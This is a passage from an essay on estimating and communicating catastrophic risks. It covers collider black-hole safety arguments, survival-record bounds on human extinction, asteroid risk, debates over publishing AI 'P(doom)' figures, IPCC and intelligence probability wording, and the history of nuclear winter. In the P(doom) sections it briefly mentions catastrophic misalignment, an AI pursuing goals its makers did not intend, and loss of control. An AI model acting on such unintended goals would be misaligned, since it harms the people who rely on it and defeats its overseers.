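The two ranges in the third layer overlap, so no distance falls outside both. The stars are mainly white dwarfs, which pack about the mass of the Sun into a volume like the Earth's. They are dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole, which would then consume the star roughly 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth. Giddings and Mangano listed eight white dwarfs that are heavy enough to stop the black holes and have magnetic fields weak enough to let the cosmic rays reach their surfaces. Their ages range from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years.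 Where Giddings and Mangano were uncertain, they assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

Ord and colleagues praised this design. If three arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail only once in a billion cases. But if there were a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared mistake that defeated all three, the overall chance of failure would be at least 1 in 10,000. The first two layers, however, are linked in a way that helps. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably also wrong about how black holes lose their charge, and charged black holes are the ones that the survival of the Earth and Sun rules out.

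Even so, Ord and colleagues did not think the safety report settled the question. If the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, expected deaths would stay under the limit of 1,000 only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for such a figure.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. The layered argument is much more convincing than this number, which no human argument could support as an overall probability. If the argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10^37.

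It also applies only to the energies that Giddings and Mangano studied. When physicists proposed a collider about seven times as powerful, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) re-examined the production, trapping and stellar evidence in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*.

### What a long survival can show

A record of survival can put an upper limit on a risk without any model of its causes. If a disaster has a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is e^(−*rn*), which drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if nothing has happened in *n* years, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/*n*. This rule gives the 0.3% limit in the earlier example of 1,000 reactor-years without an accident.

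The bounds based on the Moon's survival did not meet this standard. In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that a risk as high as the published bounds would have given the Moon a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. Requiring 95% confidence would make the bounds about three times higher.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies the same reasoning to our species. For several starting dates, it identifies the extinction rates that would have made survival until now very unlikely. The next table gives the paper's limits, and the middle column gives the limits from the 3/*n* rule.

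| Length of the record | Yearly limit if survival had a 10% chance | 5% chance | One in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the natural risk is "almost guaranteed" to be below 1 in 14,000 a year. This limit covers every natural cause, including those nobody has thought of, which a list of known hazards would leave out.

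### Only survivors can look back

The obvious difficulty is the anthropic shadow mentioned earlier, since only species that survive can study their past. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates it with a simple model, to which we can add numbers. Suppose 100 planets each have a 50% chance of a catastrophe that 10% of populations survive. Fifty planets escape the catastrophe and five more have survivors, so only 5 of the 55 remaining populations find a catastrophe in their history. They would estimate the risk at 9% when it was 50%.

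In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the Earth's long survival gives "a false sense of security" about disasters such as those feared at colliders. Other planets and very old stars are better evidence, because we would still be here if they had been destroyed. Their survival doesn't help with *vacuum decay*, in which empty space would collapse into a lower-energy state, because the destruction would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming. Physicists disagree about whether vacuum decay is possible. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), 20 experts put the chance that our vacuum could decay in this way at 45% on average, with answers from about 0% to 95%.

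To bound the risk of vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters that sterilize planets were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that natural disasters of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. They also assumed that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times more likely than colliders to cause one, which put the yearly risk from colliders below one in a trillion.

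Tegmark and Bostrom corrected an oversight in the earlier safety arguments, but their own argument also needed correction. Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the formation date gives no information about disasters that can only strike a planet after it has formed. This objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which could also destroy a region before it had planets. Kent also noted that the Brookhaven physicists' most cautious assumptions supported a factor of only 10, instead of 1,000, which would raise the limit to one in 10 billion.

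Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the same bias could undermine their limit on the rate of human extinction. They assumed that early humans had to take a further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their past. In one model, this step could happen by chance at any time. If extinction were very frequent, the few lineages that reached the step would have done so unusually quickly, so their histories would be short. Our long history is therefore still evidence against a high rate. In this model, the bias changes the limit by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the step is.

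Their answer fails if the step takes a fixed time. If no species could develop science in under 200,000 years, every observer's species would have survived at least that long, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because cultural development depends partly on chance. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools about 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe. This is reasonable evidence against a fixed timetable, although art is very different from science.

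They also checked their limits against evidence less affected by this bias. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, typical mammal species have extinction rates well below the limit, and the fossil record shows only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

### Why new technologies fall outside the limit

The calculation assumes that the risk has stayed the same or fallen. Our ancestors survived 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, so their survival is no evidence about the risks from these. The record for nuclear weapons is only about 81 years long, so the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 3.7% a year. For a technology that has existed for four years, the rule can't exclude a 50% chance of extinction each year.

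Snyder-Beattie and colleagues expect human-made risks to be larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit for natural risk. This calculation is much weaker than the limit because it relies on one politician's impression and an assumed percentage.

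Colliders are an unusual case because similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. Physicists can use that long record to assess a new machine, once they have allowed for the differences in speed. AI has no natural counterpart.

### Asteroids

The risk from asteroids is easier to estimate because small ones hit the Earth often. Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of the risk of extinction from AI but accept them for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate the energy of impacts to their frequency. They can then extend that relationship to larger impacts that nobody has seen, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

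Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that asteroids at least 1 kilometer across arrive about every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 kilometers across about every 6 million years. If we extend a straight line through these figures on logarithmic axes, we get a 10-kilometer asteroid about every 17 million years. Kent cites an estimate of about every 100 million years, so the extrapolation is off by a factor of about six. By comparison, plausible changes in the slope altered titotal's extrapolation from terrorist attacks by a factor of billions. Old data on asteroids also remain relevant because asteroid orbits don't depend on technology or politics.

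The harm from asteroid impacts is less certain than their frequency. Some researchers think a 1-kilometer asteroid would not cause a global catastrophe. A smaller one might cause a catastrophe if a government mistook the impact for a nuclear attack and retaliated, and counts of past impacts cannot measure that risk.

For the natural part of the risk, humanity's survival record can also limit the probability of extinction if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues could only guess. Suppose astronomers calculate a yearly extinction risk from asteroids of 1 in 100 million, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed. Even if it is, humanity's 200,000-year record suggests that the true risk is no higher than about 1 in 67,000 a year. The possible flaw therefore adds at most 1.5 in 100 million, for a total of at most about 2.5 in 100 million. Nobody can do the same calculation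 for AI, because humanity has no long record of surviving it.

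## Should the published figure be a probability, a range, a phrase or no number?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Such a probability is commonly called P(doom). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, compares this with the view of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), researchers inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody outside would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. Hubinger's colleagues and the public may therefore have understood his figure quite differently.

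### The case for keeping such numbers out of policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to these numbers on grounds of legitimacy as well as accuracy. A government that restricts what people may do, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, must justify the restriction to the people it burdens, whereas someone quoting odds on a horse race doesn't have to give anyone a reason. If the government relies on a forecaster's probability, the forecaster has to supply that justification. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence, and the number itself would carry no authority.

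They know of only three ways to persuade a skeptic. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, where choosing a different set of drivers for comparison might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as past cases, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to deduce a probability from a trusted theory. Sherlock Holmes once put the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds, because he had worked out everything about the man's plan except which plaster bust hid a jewel. Nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is to rely on personal judgment backed by a track record, but the scoring calculation discussed earlier suggests that track records reveal little about how well someone forecasts rare disasters.

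Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the numbers communicate much. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimate is about a thousand times lower. They think policymakers who hear these precise-looking numbers come away with only the vague fears that the experts started with.

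They do not object to extinction forecasts as academic work, and they want governments to use forecasts of nearer, more measurable things, such as AI's effects on jobs.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, restates the argument that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". It adds that a cost-benefit calculation would fail even with a good probability, because nobody knows whether some policies would raise or lower the risk. It favors policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections.

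In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how fast AI would improve in areas such as hacking. The changes of mind in their summary don't concern probabilities. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reports that they did not respond directly to Hubinger's 10%.

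### What defenders of numbers reply

A claim about risk is still a guess when it leaves out the number. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), a claim that requires comparing the risk with restrictions to the risk without them. They have since given reasons, for example that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, but forecasters who publish numbers give the same kind of reasons. A government that doesn't restrict AI is also acting on a view about how large the danger is.

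Numbers also let readers follow a changing opinion. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility" in late January, but listeners couldn't tell from that phrase whether the danger was growing. Outsiders can track changes in extinction forecasts the same way, but they can't score those forecasts for accuracy.

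Forecasting smaller disasters as well is a partial remedy, because people could observe whether they happen. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses starting at a thousand lives or a billion pounds. The same forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Accurate forecasts of the smaller losses would be some evidence that the forecasts of larger ones are reliable, although the causes might differ.

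Stating numbers can also expose contradictions. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She also sees a 1% chance that AI will enable a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, and says such an attack would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. Multiplying the last two figures gives one in 100,000, ten times her estimate for all routes to catastrophe combined. If she had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that a major cyberattack would "worry" her, nobody could have noticed the contradiction.

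A reader who commented on the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently call restrictions unnecessary, so governments should also ask whether their policies would help if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, so they examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. Placing the burden there is a political principle, and it is weaker when an activity endangers people who never agreed to it. Regulators of nuclear waste, for example, expect the operator to show that the risk is low enough.

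Another reader objected to both sides that an official needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single overall probability doesn't show. If everyone were sure that governments would deflect any large asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but only because of the deflection. Likewise, a forecaster may put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% because she expects strict regulation. An official who decided not to regulate because of her 5% would make that assumption false.

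Together, the replies justify stating numbers in public debate. But they don't answer the demand for an explanation, and an unexplained estimate of 10% is still a poor reason to restrict anyone.

### Ranges, belief and plausibility

An analyst who can't defend a single probability may be able to defend an interval. Suppose she puts a risk between 0.1% and 10% and declines to say where in between. A safety measure that removes a tenth of the risk would reduce it by between 0.01 and 1 percentage points. If a reduction of 0.005 points is enough to justify the measure's cost, the measure is worth adopting wherever the risk lies in the interval. If it takes a reduction of 0.1 points, the measure is worth adopting only when the risk is at least 1%, so the decision depends on a figure that she can't supply. She also has to justify the ends of the interval, and for AI extinction an interval she could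 defend might be too wide to guide many decisions.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes measures that separate randomness from ignorance. *Belief* in an outcome is the share of cases in which the evidence supports it, and *plausibility* is the share in which the evidence has not ruled it out. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might also have stars. If somebody insists on a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

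An expert estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe would divide a total of 1 among certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe as C/(C + N). An expert who assigns 0.25, 0.75 and 0 therefore gets the same probability, 25%, as one who assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 and so admits to knowing almost nothing. The plausibility of catastrophe, which is C plus ignorance, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

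The result depends on which formula we choose. If we instead divide the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the probability of a star rises from 1/3 to 5/12, and the ignorant expert's probability of catastrophe rises from 25% to almost 50%.

Combining experts' estimates involves more choices. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and shows that the combined result depends on what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%. Where the experts contradict each other, Dempster's rule redistributes the conflicting weight among the other outcomes in proportion to their weight, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

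| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Combining rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |

The 32% exceeds both experts' figures because the rules treat the experts as independent sources of evidence. Experts on AI mostly read the same papers, and when sources overlap like this, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average.

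Lohn concedes that the rules can give strange results and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. A high plausibility figure could also mislead people, since a newspaper might report that catastrophe is "99.7% plausible" when the expert meant "I don't know". The most useful part of Lohn's proposal, which needs no new mathematics, is that policymakers should keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

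### Scenarios without probabilities

Planners can also describe several futures without saying how likely each is. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a maker of mainframe computers. Its planners forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. They would have seen this risk if they had considered a scenario in which customers bought small machines, whatever its probability, but not from even a perfect forecast of total demand.

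When a report gives no probabilities, readers tend to supply their own. The emissions scenarios that climate scientists use carry no official likelihoods, and many people came to treat the highest one as the expected future. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as "business as usual".

### Two official vocabularies

Most people who avoid numbers use phrases. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Such phrases can mean very different odds to different people. In 1951, Sherman Kent's office at the CIA called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds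 they had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

The IPCC has its authors assess confidence and likelihood separately. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the strength of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high). Likelihood words stand for ranges of probability, and authors use them only when they can support a probability. Unless they say otherwise, a likelihood word also implies high or very high confidence. The panel revised its guidance in 2010, the same year that the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, criticized authors for attaching "high confidence" to vague statements with little evidence.

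US intelligence agencies follow *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (ICD 203), which divides probabilities from 1% to 99% into seven bands and gives each band two interchangeable terms, such as "likely" and "probable". Analysts may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two. The CIA's 2025 statement on COVID-19 appears to break this rule by combining "low confidence" with "more likely".

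| Wording | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (ICD 203) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

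The same words have different meanings in the two systems. An event with a 15% chance is "unlikely" to the IPCC and "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so "likely" can correctly describe an event with a 95% chance.

The IPCC has changed how it words the risk of an Atlantic circulation collapse. In 2019 its special report on the oceans said with medium confidence that a collapse this century was "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%. In 2021 the panel dropped the likelihood term and expressed medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100. This is arguably more honest given the disputes over the models, but it no longer gives readers an upper limit on the probability. For sea level, the panel gave a size without a probability in 2021, saying with low confidence that a rise approaching 2 meters by 2100 under very high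 emissions "cannot be ruled out".

The AI experts' median forecast in the 2022 tournament was a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Given this estimate, an intelligence analyst might write, "There is almost no chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. We have low confidence in this judgment because past cases offer little guidance and experts disagree widely." IPCC authors could use "extremely unlikely", an optional term for 0 to 5%, and add "low confidence". More probably, they would follow the sea-level example and write that extinction cannot be ruled out.

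Many people would find "almost no chance" an odd description of a 3% risk to everyone alive. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% falls below the lowest ICD 203 band, so the directive has no term for it. The IPCC's lowest term covers it, but also covers a probability of one in a billion. Both scales suit ordinary events better than extreme ones, where a factor of a thousand can determine whether a risk deserves attention.

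### How readers take the words

David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and several colleagues have tested how readers interpret the IPCC's probability phrases. In a 2009 experiment, 223 volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities that the authors had in mind. Their estimates for both "very likely" and "very unlikely" were closer to 50% than the panel intended. In 2014 Budescu's team reported the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the phrases apart.

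Readers interpret a probability phrase more accurately when its numerical range appears beside it. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people in 2019. Without any guide, 32% of answers on average matched the official meaning. With the range in brackets right after the phrase, 66% matched, so a third were still wrong. A table that readers had to open in another window, or a note that appeared when they pointed at the phrase, made little difference.

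Replacing a number with a phrase also loses information, however readers interpret the phrase. When Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to categories like those intelligence analysts use, the forecasts consistently became less accurate. Those questions had outcomes within a fairly short time, so the result shows that skilled forecasters' finer distinctions are real in geopolitics, but not that anyone can distinguish a 3% chance of AI extinction from a 5% chance.

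In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, as officials often fear. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some participants saw a figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and some read that it might be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

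John Kerr and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in several countries. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. Further studies found similarly small effects for forecasts and for economic and environmental figures. The evidence on warnings given only in words was mixed.

Trust falls more clearly when people learn that the evidence is weak. Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans information about eye protection against COVID-19. Those told that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less than those told nothing about its quality, by a quarter of a standard deviation. This effect is small and arguably appropriate, since readers should rely less on weak evidence. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, who reviewed experiments of this kind in 2020, found that error ranges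 usually did not reduce trust but that disagreement among scientists often did.

The reassuring results mostly concern figures such as unemployment, which have fairly narrow ranges. The AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament varied far more, and their range reflects disagreement more than measurement error. Readers might trust that range much less than one around an unemployment figure.

Numbers could also make decision-makers rash by making guesses look more precise than they are. Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this on national security professionals in 2017. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering information, than those who received phrases. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers increased overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. The danger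 that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may therefore affect the people who produce the numbers more than those who read them.

### Equal probabilities, unequal evidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser argued in 2018 that two forecasts with the same probability can call for different decisions. They separate three things that people usually group under "confidence": how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate is likely to change as new information arrives. In their experiments, each of these affected national security professionals' decisions differently.

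Whether to wait before acting on an estimate depends on how much further evidence is likely to change it. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the question, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, so it would have been premature to respond to the announcement by immediately building a spacecraft to deflect YR4. A 2% chance of nuclear war would be different, because watching for another few months would probably leave the estimate close to 2%.

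A single published probability can conceal different views of the risk. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. One thinks that any advanced AI carries a 5% risk. The other gives a 5% probability to a theory that implies catastrophe is certain, and thinks there is no danger if the theory is false. An experiment that tested the theory would be very useful to the second researcher, whose estimate would move to nearly 0% or 100%, but might be no use to the first.

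Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasts do badly on two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's standards, the reliability of the evidence and the spread of opinion. They are less consistent about whether new information could change the estimates. In 2024 they wrote that hardly any evidence could change anyone's beliefs about extinction from AI. In 2025 they classed catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show whether the true risk is zero. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that governments can set such risks aside. If research can settle the question soon, governments have good reason to pay for it before taking costly and irreversible steps. If it can't, they will have to decide with the evidence they have, because waiting will not give them a better number.

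## When should an alarming estimate be announced, and who should review it?

Researchers who estimate the effects of a nuclear war can't wait for the outcome before they publish, so they have to decide how much checking is enough. The five scientists who introduced the idea of nuclear winter in 1983 told the public nearly eight weeks before their paper appeared, and people still argue about whether they should have waited.

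### How nuclear winter reached the public

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from fires after a nuclear war would block sunlight, but they did not estimate how far temperatures would fall. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan took up that question in a study known by their initials, TTAPS. Sagan wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that almost 100 scientists heard the findings in detail at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held from 22 to 26 April 1983. The meeting was closed to the public.

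On 30 October, Sagan described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement that reached more than 10 million Americans. The next day, at a conference in Washington, he told scientists and reporters that he wished his account "were only a ghost story", according to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. *Science* published the TTAPS paper on 23 December, 54 days after the *Parade* article.

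In the study's main scenario, about 10,400 explosions totaling 5,000 megatons cooled Northern Hemisphere land to an average of −23°C within three weeks. In another scenario, 1,000 explosions totaling only 100 megatons, all over cities, caused two months of subfreezing temperatures. The smaller war mattered more for policy because it implied that a small fraction of the world's weapons could cause a catastrophe. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, report that Sagan put the threshold for such a catastrophe at 500 to 2,000 warheads worldwide. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 18,000 long-range warheads, and would have had to give up roughly 90% or more of them to stay below it.

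### The case for speaking early

Some officials in the Reagan administration thought that the United States could win, or at least survive, a nuclear war. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* explains that Sagan did not expect a scientific paper alone to change their minds. Three of the scientists who worked on the nuclear winter study were at a NASA research center whose director objected to it because he feared antagonizing the administration. He dropped his objections only after Sagan intervened, and a less famous scientist might not have persuaded him.

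The main result also had support that the public couldn't see. In August 1983, Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues finished a report for Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, titled *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* and marked as internal. They simulated a war with about 6,300 warheads and found that smoke could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90% or more and cool the land by 5 to 10°C on average, and by up to 30°C in the middle of continents. They described the results as in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS, according to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a reprint of an account by the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents.

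The laboratory made some of this work public that same month, when one of the project's leaders presented climate estimates at a conference in Sicily, later issued as MacCracken (1983), in *Nuclear War*. But Livermore's agreement would have been a better reason to believe Sagan than anything in *Parade*. It was only a partial replication, since both teams were following up the same 1982 article and had to simplify the same poorly understood processes. For example, the Livermore team assumed that the atmosphere would remove smoke at its normal rate, while admitting that this was "clearly not valid".

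The argument from urgency is weaker. If the chance of nuclear war was 1% a year, the chance of one starting during those 54 days was about 0.15%, and no warning could have eliminated it. Speaking early is most useful when someone will make an important decision before the review is finished. West Germany's parliament did make one such decision in those weeks, approving new American missiles on 22 November. But Sagan was mainly calling for huge cuts in the world's arsenals, which would have taken years.

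### The case against

In 1985 the libertarian magazine Reason published a detailed criticism, *Nuclear Winter*. It reported that the organizers of the Washington conference had hired the publicity firm Porter & Novelli in April, the month of the closed meeting, for a campaign that eventually cost $100,000. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) quotes harsher criticism from two scientists. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember, and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject was notorious for "its lack of scientific integrity".

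For nearly eight weeks, reporters could repeat the conclusion while most scientists couldn't read the assumptions. This was a more serious problem than hiring publicists, which doesn't make a calculation wrong. Sagan also cited support that his readers couldn't check. That winter he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that a National Academy of Sciences panel had reached similar conclusions, but the panel's report did not come out until December 1984.

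The public version was also more confident than the paper. TTAPS acknowledged large uncertainties and wrote that human extinction "cannot be excluded". In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan wrote that the study "demonstrates that severe and prolonged low temperatures would follow a nuclear war". The same article opens with the principle that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than other claims. Three years later, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz 1986), an attack published in the *Wall Street Journal*, began by quoting that principle against Sagan.

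Sagan thanked Rathjens and the physicist Edward Teller, another prominent critic, for discussing or reviewing a draft of the *Foreign Affairs* article, and said they were not responsible for its conclusions. But the public learns little from the names of eminent readers without also learning what they objected to.

Sagan called deep cuts in nuclear weapons an "apparently inescapable conclusion", but others used the same science to support very different policies. Reason argued that it strengthened the case for missile defense and for aiming at military sites instead of cities. President Reagan used it to justify his missile defense program, and the Defense Department said it made deterrence more important. Choosing between these policies requires assumptions about how governments behave as well as a temperature estimate. By publishing the estimate and the proposal together, Sagan gave people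 who disliked the proposal a reason to doubt the estimate.

### What later studies kept

TTAPS used a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air. The model spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere instantly and left out the heat that oceans would supply to the land. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research used a three-dimensional model with winds and oceans. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986), they found milder and shorter cooling, closer to autumn than winter, and gave the original apocalyptic conclusions "a vanishingly low level of probability". They still thought disrupted farming and trade could threaten people far from the war.

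Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies in the eight years after TTAPS. Many found less drastic effects, but most still found significant ones worldwide. Researchers who returned to the subject in 2007 with better models estimated that a large war would cool the world by 7 to 8°C, with about 4°C of cooling left after a decade. TTAPS had predicted below-average temperatures for about 300 days. Later work therefore predicted less severe but much longer cooling. The claim that scientists "debunked" nuclear winter in 1986 leaves out this longer duration.

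Scientists who agreed that the danger was real disagreed about whether the question was settled. Malone wrote in a 1989 letter, *Nuclear Winter*, that a three-year study by 300 scientists had resolved it in 1985. Almost 40 years later, Scouras and colleagues consider it unresolved. Toon, one of the original five, now separates the parts of the problem. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's notice for a lecture he gave that October, describes deaths from blast and burns as "relatively easy to compute" and deaths from environmental changes as hard to predict. Sagan could have made that distinction in *Parade* in one sentence.

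### The Kuwait oil fires

Researchers tried to test the smoke estimates on real fires. In 1986 they burned 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles and flew aircraft through the plume to measure how much sunlight it blocked (Science Musings, 1986). A much larger test came in 1991, when Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait.

In January, before most of the wells were burning, Sagan warned on American television that smoke could reach the upper atmosphere and damage harvests across South Asia. He compared the possible effect to the eruption of Tambora in 1815, which caused a "year without a summer". The physicist Fred Singer replied that the smoke would rise about 900 meters and wash out within days. Most of the smoke rose to a few kilometers, higher than Singer had predicted, but it stayed far below the stratosphere and had no significant global effect. Sagan later acknowledged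 that Asia had been spared, though temperatures around the Persian Gulf had fallen by 4 to 6°C.

Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke studied the plume from aircraft and reported in *Science* in 1992 that the fires emitted fewer particles than expected and that the smoke was less black, stayed low and disappeared quickly. These findings count against Sagan's forecast and suggest that scientists had overestimated several parts of the source term together. But the wells emitted about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day and would have taken four years to produce the 5 million tonnes in the standard India–Pakistan scenario. They also burned as hundreds of separate fires, so they couldn't show how high a single firestorm covering many square kilometers would lift its smoke. Smoke from the 2017 Canadian wildfire, which started much higher, climbed far into the stratosphere.

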